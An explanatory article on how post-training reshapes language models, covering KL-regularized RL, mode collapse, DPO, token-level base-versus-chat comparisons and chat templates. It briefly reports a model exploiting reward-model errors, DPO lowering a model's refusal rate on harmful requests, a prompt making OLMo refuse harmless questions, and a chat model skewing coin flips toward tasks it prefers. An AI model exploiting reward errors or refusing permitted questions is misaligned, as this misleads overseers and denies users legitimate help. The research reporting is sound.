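GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examine the optimum by comparing two responses at a time. The constant Z cancels, which leaves

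log [P*(A) / P*(B)] = log [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B) / β

With β = 0.001, a reportedly common value, a reward gap of 0.1 adds 100 to the log-ratio, which multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A reward model can easily score two equally good responses 0.1 apart, so at this setting the optimal distribution would almost always put nearly all its probability on a single response.

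When two responses have different rewards, β determines which is more likely. In the three-response example, the second and third responses are equally likely at β = 0.91. Above that value, the second is more likely because the reference model gives it a higher probability, and below it, the third is more likely because its reward is higher.

At the optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model but doesn't change this ratio. Equal rewards are common in RLVR, where every correct answer usually earns 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, the optimal model does too.

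GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the rewards called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses, the algorithm picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, the anchor z, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β [log P_ref(z) − log P_ref(y)]

The added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference. With a threshold of 1 in the three-response example, the second response becomes the anchor. At β = 0.2, the third response's reward drops from 2 to 1.22, and the optimal probabilities of the three responses become 0.007, 0.497 and 0.497. The two good responses are now equally likely, although the third originally had the higher reward.

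One test of MARA used a small Qwen2.5 model trained to answer with either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. All but one of the runs with the ordinary method ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both answers in nearly equal numbers. Results on open-ended chat were less clear. MARA scored higher on a reward model not used in training, and its responses fell into 4.14 distinct groups on average, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary method it modified. The standard errors were about 0.24, so the gain in variety may be due to chance. MARA also removes a protection against errors in the reward model. If the reward model wrongly scores nonsense above the threshold, MARA's target makes that nonsense as likely as any good response.

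In the test with 1 and 2, the ordinary runs eliminated one of the answers, although the formula implies that equal rewards should preserve the base model's ratio. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes the same mismatch in RLVR generally. The optimum does not require a change in the ratio between correct responses, yet trained models lose variety.

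Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds rather than on the distribution it ends at. A model that learns from its own samples trains more often on responses it is already likely to give. On average, each update changes a response's logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average.

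A model might give three answers probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, where the first is wrong and the other two are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. Training pushes each of them up in proportion to its probability times its advantage, or 0.18 and 0.06, so the more likely one gains more. If small steps like this continue until the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

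Sinha and colleagues describe such collapse as unavoidable even with a KL penalty. That is too strong, because the penalty changes the objective, and the new optimum keeps the ratio at 3 to 1. But a small penalty does little to prevent collapse. If a reference model were split 80 to 20 between two correct answers, abandoning the second would raise the divergence by 0.22. At β = 0.001, the resulting penalty would be only 0.0002 of reward, a difference easily lost in the noise of training.

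### DPO: the same optimum without a reward model

RLHF requires a reward model and repeated sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues removed both steps by using the formula in reverse. If every reward function has an optimal model, then a model can also stand for the reward function that would make it optimal:

r(y) = β log [P*(y) / P_ref(y)] + β log Z

Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and log Z is the same for both, so it cancels. In the table, for example, the third response became 3.43 times as likely at β = 1 and the second 1.26 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.23 and 0.23, which differ by 1, the gap in reward.

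Direct preference optimisation puts this expression into the reward model's loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log [P(preferred) / P_ref(preferred)] − β log [P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected)])

Developers can train the language model itself to predict which response people chose. Each update pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. Both pushes change the same weights, so the preferred response can still end up less likely. Their strength is proportional to the probability that the model's implied rewards give to the wrong choice. That probability starts at 50%, because the model is identical to its reference and the two responses have equal implied rewards. It falls to 12% once the preferred response's implied reward is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

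DPO and RLHF share an optimum only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons cover the responses that matter. RLHF is less vulnerable to gaps in the comparisons because the reward model scores whatever the language model generates during training, including responses that no one compared. The DPO loss includes only the responses in its dataset, so it doesn't directly control the probabilities of other responses.

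Preference training's dependence on differences between responses can also be useful. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse. The same kind of text improved the model when they paired it with weaker reasoning from Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO. The model could still learn from the contrast between the two responses, even though it had little left to learn by imitating the better one.

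### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

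A fall of this kind isn't always an error, because under the formula a response becomes less likely whenever its reward is below β log Z. In the three-response example at β = 0.2, that threshold is 1.54. The first and second responses both lose probability, although the second goes from half as likely as the first to 74 times as likely. The probability they lose goes to the third response, which is better, whereas DPO can move probability to a response that nobody has judged.

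Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

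This happens because of how a model computes its logits. Each token has a vector of numbers, and its logit measures how well that vector aligns with the model's internal summary of the text so far. The DPO update moves this summary in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For "No" and "Never", much of the shared meaning cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No" and may align better with "Yes". Longer responses have a similar problem when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly.

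The same effect made a model less safe when Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They developed a score for how similarly the model represents the two responses in a pair, and removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the drop. This worked better than the common remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability. Preference data therefore needs correct labels and a clear difference between the two responses in each pair.

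### Where practice departs from the formula

Training rarely reaches the optimum. Developers stop when test scores level off or start to fall, and Ettinger and colleagues found that early stopping was important for DPO. When training stops early, the model is still fairly close to its reference, whatever the value of β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes early stopping as an implicit KL penalty and argues that an explicit one often adds little to it. In experiments it cites, models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the reward model at the same divergence, but no higher on the true reward that the reward model was meant to measure. The Bayesian result doesn't strictly apply when training stops partway, so it describes the direction of training better than the final distribution.

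Reward models also make mistakes, and the formula shows how much harm these can do. Suppose that the third response in the example has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The reference distribution has an expected true reward of 0.30. The optimum at β = 1 raises this to 0.38, because the second response also gains probability. The optimum at β = 0.2 reduces it to 0.02. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty in RLHF exists largely to keep the model from exploiting such errors.

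Even when developers include the penalty, their software may not optimise it correctly. Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible responses, so training programs estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the weights in the wrong direction. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio log [P(y) / P_ref(y)] for each sampled response. Subtracting β times this log-ratio from the reward gives the correct push on average, but adding it to the loss and differentiating gives a push that averages zero, so the penalty contributes only noise.

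GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts a different estimate into the loss. The gradient of that estimate is also biased, so training doesn't aim at P*. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. Training with the GRPO version was stable, but subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward gave better results in mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

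Some current recipes, including Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues call omitting it common practice and report that doing so caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the reference model didn't fit into the memory of its developers' two processors.

The evidence on whether the penalty helps is mixed. *AGPO* (2026) reports 30.1% accuracy on AIME 2024 without the penalty and 28.5% with it at β = 0.001, though performance without it declined after hundreds more training steps. AGPO works mainly by making wrong answers less likely, which may reduce its need for a penalty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were rare. But those models started from random weights, and the penalty tied them to their own recent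 versions rather than to a fixed reference model.

Without the penalty, β is zero and the formula no longer applies. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that the optimum is then degenerate. If one response is best, the optimum gives it all the probability. If many correct answers all earn 1, every distribution that avoids wrong answers is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer, so the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. GRPO still limits each update, because it stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set factor since the model sampled the response, but many updates can still move the model far from its reference.

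The base model then matters only as a starting point, but that can determine what the model learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Under the formula, a response that starts at 0.5% should reach 43% at β = 0.2 if it is the only one to earn a reward of 1. But a model that learns from its own samples can't reinforce a response it never produces. Clay and colleagues overcame this by giving partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, so the model could improve before it first produced the whole quotation.

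## Where in a response do base and chat models differ?

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a response far more likely by raising every token's probability a little or a few tokens' probabilities a lot. To find out which happens, researchers run a base model and its chat version on the same text and compare their predictions at each position.

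### Looking up the chat model's words in the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, made this comparison in three steps:

1. The chat model answers a question, always choosing its most likely next token.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model reads the question and everything the chat model has written so far, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
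3. The researchers rank the base model's candidates by probability and look up the token that the chat model chose. They call the position unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, on 1,000 questions. Given the same preceding text, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. The chat model's token also rarely fell outside the top three in two other pairs of models from 2023, whose chat versions had been trained only with SFT.

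Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as polite openings ("Thank", "Great"), connecting words ("However"), the numbers that start a list, and the apologies that introduce a refusal. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all unshifted. The gap between the models was widest at the start of a response and shrank as the response went on. Lin and colleagues took these results as support for the hypothesis that chat training is superficial.

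### One word can turn an answer around

The method misses some differences between the models because the base model only continues text the chat model has already written. Suppose someone asks both models whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The base model's most likely first tokens are "Yes" at 0.50, "I" at 0.20, "It" at 0.10 and "No" at 0.05, while the chat model gives "No" a probability of 0.90. The chat model answers, "No, it is far too narrow to see from there."

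With punctuation, that answer has 12 tokens. "No" is fourth in the base model's ranking, so it counts as shifted. After "No", the base model might well rank every later token first, so 11 of the 12 tokens (92%) would be unshifted. But if the base model generated the first token itself, it would answer "Yes" half the time and then generate a justification for it. Fine-tuning also makes the chat model's answer 18 times as likely, even if the two models give identical probabilities to the last 11 tokens.

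The same dependence helps explain why the base and chat models differ less later in a response. By the middle of an answer, the base model has dozens of tokens of polite, well-organised prose in its context, and pretraining trained it to continue a text in the same style. Its agreement with the chat model at that point doesn't show that it would have produced such prose without those earlier tokens.

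Comparing ranks can also miss changes in probability. If both models rank each token of a 200-token response first, every position is unshifted. But if the base model gives each token a probability of 0.8 and the chat model gives it 0.9, the whole response is about 17 billion times as likely under the chat model.

### SFT moves more tokens than reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement in *The Imitation Game* for two training methods, SFT on worked solutions and reinforcement learning with GRPO. They trained the models on reasoning problems derived from programming contests.

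| Training method | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words typical of the training problems' style, such as "requested" and "allowed". After GRPO, they were more often words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

The table shows only what further training changed, not how much a chat model differs from a base model, because Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen3 models and a distilled DeepSeek model that had already gone through post-training. The SFT runs also used a learning rate five times as high as the GRPO runs, which may account for some of the difference between them.

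The contrast also appears when training starts from a true base model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, either with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model or with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. SFT changed the ranks of tokens at many positions, including tokens irrelevant to the task, while reinforcement learning changed few, mainly logical connectives such as "But" and "So".

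This difference is to be expected, because the model mostly samples tokens to which it gives high probability, while another writer's text may contain tokens it would rarely sample.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared whole next-token distributions, which avoids the problem with ranks. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it by reinforcement learning, on those models' own solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained without a KL penalty and with looser limits on each update, and at more than 98% for a more tightly constrained model.

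On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a solution, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual solutions also had isolated peaks elsewhere. SFT on the same base model produced larger changes throughout the response, with the largest also near the start.

Even if the models differ at only 2% of positions, that is 100 tokens in a 5,000-token solution. To test whether those tokens matter, the Qwen Pilot Team let one model write and replaced some of its tokens with the other model's choices. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions raised accuracy to the trained model's level, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered it to the base model's level. Unlike a count of shifted tokens, this experiment includes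 each replacement's effect on the text that follows.

Positions where the base and chat models diverge strongly can't be identified by their words alone. "The" was among the most common tokens at these positions, but the two models agreed closely at most places where it occurred.

### Guiding a base model without training it

If a few stylistic tokens determine how the rest of a response goes, a suitable prompt might supply much of what training adds. Lin and colleagues tested this with a method called URIAL, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and puts a fixed 1,011-token text before every question. The text contains general instructions for a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with example answers.

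Lin and colleagues rewrote those answers in the style of ChatGPT. The rewritten answers open with a friendly response to the question, give details in a numbered list where that suits the question, and end with a short summary. One of the three questions asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer to it is a refusal, with an explanation and suggestions for other ways to deal with the situation.

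GPT-4 then rated responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template, 4.33 with URIAL and 4.47 in its chat version. Larger or better base models scored higher with URIAL than their chat versions did. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 against 4.67, and Mistral 7B scored 4.63 against 4.44.

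These ratings somewhat favour the prompt, because they reward the engaging, orderly style of its examples. Three examples in a plainer style raised Llama 2 7B's rating only to 3.18. Lin and colleagues say that training may still be necessary for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, guided base models by letting a small chat model supply some of the words. They had noticed that base models tend to give no token a high probability at the positions where chat models differ from them. Llama 2 70B's chat version answered school mathematics problems, and they computed the base model's probabilities at each position of those answers. The base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the shifted ones.

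Their method therefore lets the large base model write until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small chat model then adds one word, and the base model continues. In one test, Llama 2 70B was asked how many slices of apple three people ate in total, if the first ate one and each of the others ate one more than the person before. The base model alone added 1 + 1 + 1 and answered 3. With occasional words from Llama 2 7B Chat, the response opened with a plan to solve the problem step by step and reached the correct answer, 6.

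The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The large models have 70, 27 and 7 billion weights respectively, and the small ones 7, 2 and 1 billion.

| | Llama 2 | Gemma 2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model alone | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Large base model with the URIAL prompt | 47.6 | 59.8 | 16.2 |
| Small chat model alone | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Large base model with words from the small chat model | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
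| Large chat model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

The URIAL prompt did worse here than on open-ended requests. It made OLMo treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them, so it scored lower than the unprompted base model.

A large base model combined with a small chat model came close to the large chat model or beat it, although the small model typically supplied only about 10% of the tokens. On one task, joining the last letters of several words, Gemma 2's large base model scored 6.7 and its small chat model 4.7, but together they scored 86.0. Scores improved a great deal with a larger base model but only a little with a larger chat model, so most of the ability in these tasks came from the base model.

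However, the small chat model determined when responses ended as well as their tone, and a base model can score lower just for continuing after its answer. The small model had also been through chat training itself, so the experiment shows how few of the probabilities changed by that training a large model needs while writing a response. It doesn't show that the training changed only those few.

### How many ways a response can continue

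Token-shift counts depend on text from the chat model. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead let each model write its own responses and measured how widely it could branch at each step. Their branching factor is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses and N is the number of tokens. It gives the number of equally likely next tokens that would make the model just as uncertain on average. An even choice among 12 tokens has a branching factor of 12. The 70/30 split between "Paris" and "Lyon", with its entropy of 0.61, has one of 1.84.

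Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor, B, from 50 responses per prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1 from the most likely tokens that together had a probability of 0.9. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models had branching factors two to five times lower than those of their base models. The difference was largest at the start of a response, where the branching factor could be about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 openings, and the chat model two or three.

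Some of that difference comes from uncertainty about what kind of text should come next, which the chat template largely removes for a chat model. The branching factor also overstates the variety of content because it counts different wordings of the same idea as different continuations.

SFT and DPO both contribute to the drop in branching factor. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

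Base models also become more predictable as they write. Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and chat models, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell as the model added more of its own text. Chat training lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper, but the decline itself comes largely from models conditioning on their own output.

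Yang and colleagues used a method from Fei and colleagues to test whether a few words could give a base model the low branching factor of a chat model. The base model, Llama 3 70B, wrote most of each response, and Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied single words where the base model's predictions were uncertain. On open-ended requests, most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, it dropped more slowly but still significantly. The base model thus already had narrow, predictable continuations for text that opens like an assistant's answer, but it was not likely to open a response that way.

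Early tokens also constrain what later sampling can change. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a reasoning model wrote several new continuations from a chosen point in its response, and a majority vote decided the answer. The vote was more accurate when the continuations branched off early. A simpler explanation than the one the paper gives is that continuations that branch off late share most of their text, including any early mistake, so a majority vote can't correct it. Yang and colleagues attribute such results to late branches being more prone to error, but a new continuation drawn from the same distribution is, on average, as likely to be correct as the one it replaces.

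## What happens when the prompt does not look like a chat?

The opening words of a response strongly affect the rest, and in ordinary use the chat template comes before them. Lambert notes that every stage of post-training relies on the template. Training therefore raises the probability of good responses in one context, and the loss does not directly measure how the model continues a bare sentence or half a web page. But the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so some of the change is bound to carry over.

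### A poem, a placeholder and a coin flip

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes several cases in which Anthropic's Claude models were given prompts that do not look like a chat. The post argues that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can write.

When given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a closing quotation mark, several closing brackets and the settings of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that combines code and text, instead of a poem. The output included a Python version number. This is a sensible prediction, because a request with nothing around it could well be a prompt stored in a programmer's file.

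The example shows that a chat model can treat a request as text to continue when the markers are missing, but it is only one sample. Marks and colleagues say that in their experience such continuations look very similar to a base model's, though they give no count. Two models can also produce similar-looking text while giving it quite different probabilities.

In the second case, the template was present, and the user's whole message was the literal text {prompt}. Programmers use braces like these to mark a slot that a program will fill in. Claude Opus 4.5 responded with the rest of a Python script that sends prompts to Anthropic's models. Anthropic's standard format labels the turns "Human" and "Assistant", and a script of this kind could contain the same labels around the same placeholder, so the text could be either a chat or part of a script.

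The template is very strong evidence that the text is a conversation, but by Bayes' rule a single message can outweigh it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that given the labels alone, the text is 10,000 times as likely to be a conversation as a script. If the message {prompt} is 100,000 times as likely to appear in a script as in a real conversation, the text is now 10 times as likely to be a script as a conversation. A template built from special tokens should cause less confusion, because those tokens don't occur in ordinary source files. Few users send messages like this one, so we can't infer much about normal conversations from this case.

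The coin-flip experiment, by contrast, suggests that the effects of training spread beyond the Assistant's turns. A user's message says that a coin will decide between two tasks, with heads for calculating the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice and tails for a task that would harm many people. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

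Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 variants. They combined five tasks the model prefers with five it disprefers, and assigned heads and tails both ways, so a bias toward the word "heads" can't explain the result. Of the total probability on the two outcomes, the chat model put substantially more than half on the one tied to the preferred task. The base model it was fine-tuned from typically stayed near 50%.

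Post-training therefore changed the model's predictions for text that the Assistant doesn't write. Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may now predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. A narrower explanation is that training made harmful text, and text that leads up to it, less likely everywhere. Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues report that chat models avoid some extremely harmful content even in plain documents. Testing coin flips between pairs of harmless tasks would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiment also kept the label for the user's turn, so it tests an unusual position within a chat rather than text outside a chat.

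### Writing the user's next message

The user's turn is a useful test because post-training rewards only the Assistant's turns. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open chat models answer a question and then write the user's next message. A judge model counted how often that message was a real follow-up, meaning it reacted to something in the conversation.

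At a temperature of 0, which always selects the most likely token, most models produced almost no follow-ups. They often repeated the original question or carried on as the Assistant. Qwen3.5 27B, for example, produced no follow-ups after the mathematics problems of GSM8K at a temperature of 0, but produced them 22% of the time at a temperature of 1. After graduate-level science questions, the same change in temperature raised its rate from 1.5% to 35.9%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K even at a temperature of 1.

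The results at a temperature of 0 understate what these models can do, because the most likely message can be unlike a typical one. Follow-ups can make up a fifth of all samples, but their wording varies so much that a repeat of the question, which is always the same string, can still be the most likely message.

The study didn't include base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the weakness. It does give another example of training that changes how a model writes the user's turn. Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen3.5 model to collaborate better over several turns. The training targeted only the quality of the Assistant's responses, but the model then also wrote more real follow-ups as the user.

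### The same weights with and without the template

A chat model differs from its base model in its weights and usually in the format of its prompts. Running the chat model without its template separates the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) did this with eight pairs of base and chat models, each with 1 to 9 billion weights. The prompts invited each model to talk about itself, for example by asking what was happening as it generated its response. A judge model recorded disclaimers, such as "I'm just a language model", and claims of experience, such as "I feel".

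In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) made a similar comparison with OLMo 2 1B and counted how often the model referred to itself as an AI. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on chat data and tested it on standard benchmarks, both with the template and with the instruction alone.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, template |
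|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers (Maczan) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience (Maczan) | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| First-person references to being an AI (Šekrst) | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
| Following precise instructions, IFEval (Yun and colleagues) | 18.0% | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| School mathematics, GSM8K (Yun and colleagues) | 26.2% | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| Short factual answers, WebQuestions (Yun and colleagues) | 9.2% | 8.9% | 3.5% |

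In the last four rows, removing the template brings the chat model most or all of the way back to the base model's score. The fine-tuned Llama model followed instructions better, but only when the prompt used the chat template it was trained on. The template lowered the score on short factual questions, and removing it recovered nearly all of the loss. One exception was MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the chat model scored about 49% with or without the template, compared with 54% for the base model. That loss came from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

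Maczan's models kept more of their trained behaviour without the chat template. With the template, their rate of disclaimers was 41 percentage points higher than the base models' rate, and without it the gap was still 24 points. These models came from large companies and had probably been through much heavier post-training than the fine-tuned Llama model, which might have made the new behaviour less dependent on the template.

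Claims of experience were most common in chat models prompted without their template. This doesn't fit the idea that removing the template simply moves a chat model partway back to its base model. Post-training seems to have made these models talk about themselves more in general, while the template suppressed claims of experience.

Maczan also looked at the models' internal activations. Without the template, a chat model's activations were on average 38% of the way from those of its base model to those it has with the template. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that separates disclaimers from other text. Adding this direction to Gemma 2 9B's activations without the template raised its disclaimer rate from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. A random change of the same size had little effect on two of the models but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points,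 so the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

Researchers comparing base and chat models in style or calibration must choose a prompt format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which describes a method for inferring from models' outputs which ones are related, recommends leaving out the chat template. This improved the method's accuracy by 1 to 3%, a small gain compared with margins of error of about 5 points. Prompts without the template allow a fairer comparison of weights, but they miss much of what users of a chat model would see.

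### The template and variety

Yun and colleagues mainly studied how varied chat models' responses are. They ran five models on nine tasks, such as completing stories and recommending travel destinations, sampling at a temperature of 1. For most tasks, they measured how much responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. For the open-ended ones, they measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles that came up.

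Responses were more varied when the model received the bare instruction, without the chat template, in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average distance between completions of the same short story doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. The entropy of Qwen2.5 7B's travel destinations rose from 1.0 to 3.4. If the entropy was calculated with natural logarithms, that is like going from 3 equally likely destinations to 29. Two of the four exceptions were Qwen2.5's news topics and book titles, which were slightly more varied with the template.

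Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety a little, and replacing them with the plain words "user" and "assistant" increased it more, but variety stayed well below that of the bare instruction. The general layout of a conversation therefore causes much of the loss of variety, even without the exact tokens from training. Choosing at random among several chat templates didn't increase variety. With the template, entropy was lower from the first tokens of a response, and raising the temperature added less variety.

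*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compares 50 metaphors about time from each of fourteen models. The metaphors were much more diverse without chat templates, and described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The template therefore also seems to make different companies' models more alike.

Some of the extra variety may be of little use. A chat model that sometimes continues a bare instruction as a document, as Claude did with the cat poem, will produce responses that differ widely in meaning, but it won't produce more good stories. Yun and colleagues found that quality was lower without the template. They sampled up to 32 responses to each of 805 requests and used a reward model to pick the best. Responses generated with the template won more often at every number of samples.

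Another model, fine-tuned on the same data without any chat formatting, learned the bare instruction as its prompt format. It scored at least as well as the templated model on GSM8K (43.6%) and IFEval (31.4%), so good answers don't require a template, only the same format in training and use. Its responses to factual questions were much more varied than the templated model's. But on two of the three story tasks its variety was only slightly higher (0.40 against 0.36 on one of them), and clearly below the 0.47 that the templated model reached without its template. On those tasks, much of the variety gained by dropping the template probably comes from using a prompt format that the model wasn't fine-tuned on, rather than from the absence of chat markers itself.

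### Base models that have already read chats

A chat model can behave like a base model when the prompt lacks its chat template, and a chat format can make a base model behave like a chat model. In Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model correctly answers a question about the capital of France when the prompt puts "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, but then it also writes the user's next question.

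Some recent base models answer questions without the labels. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and used another model to classify each response as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every question when the prompt contained only the question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant.

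Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower when the prompt added a format to the question. It averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's own chat template and 23.8% with four worked examples. With a template from DeepSeek's R1 project, it scored about zero. Qwen's developers had included question-and-answer pairs from chat data in pretraining, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question to its answer without a template. If so, the bare question is the format this model was trained on, as it was for the model that Yun's team fine-tuned without a template.

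Chat data also reaches base models through web pages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although the developers had not deliberately added synthetic data. Yet of the six models Liu's team tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question. Pretraining on AI answers scattered across the web evidently doesn't make an answer the default continuation.

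Developers also select web pages that resemble chat data. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to score the quality of web pages. Its examples of good text included WildChat and UltraChat, two collections of conversations with AI models. The researchers then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the pretraining mix. So some of the ordinary-looking web text in a modern base model's training data is there because it resembles an assistant's answers.

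In a trial that held the total number of tokens constant, including the instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training. *FineInstructions* (2026) converted ordinary documents into instruction-and-answer pairs, about 300 billion tokens in the larger of two datasets, and pretrained models with 1.8 billion weights on these pairs alone. Such a model has never trained to continue an ordinary web page, so the usual contrast between base and chat models hardly applies to it.

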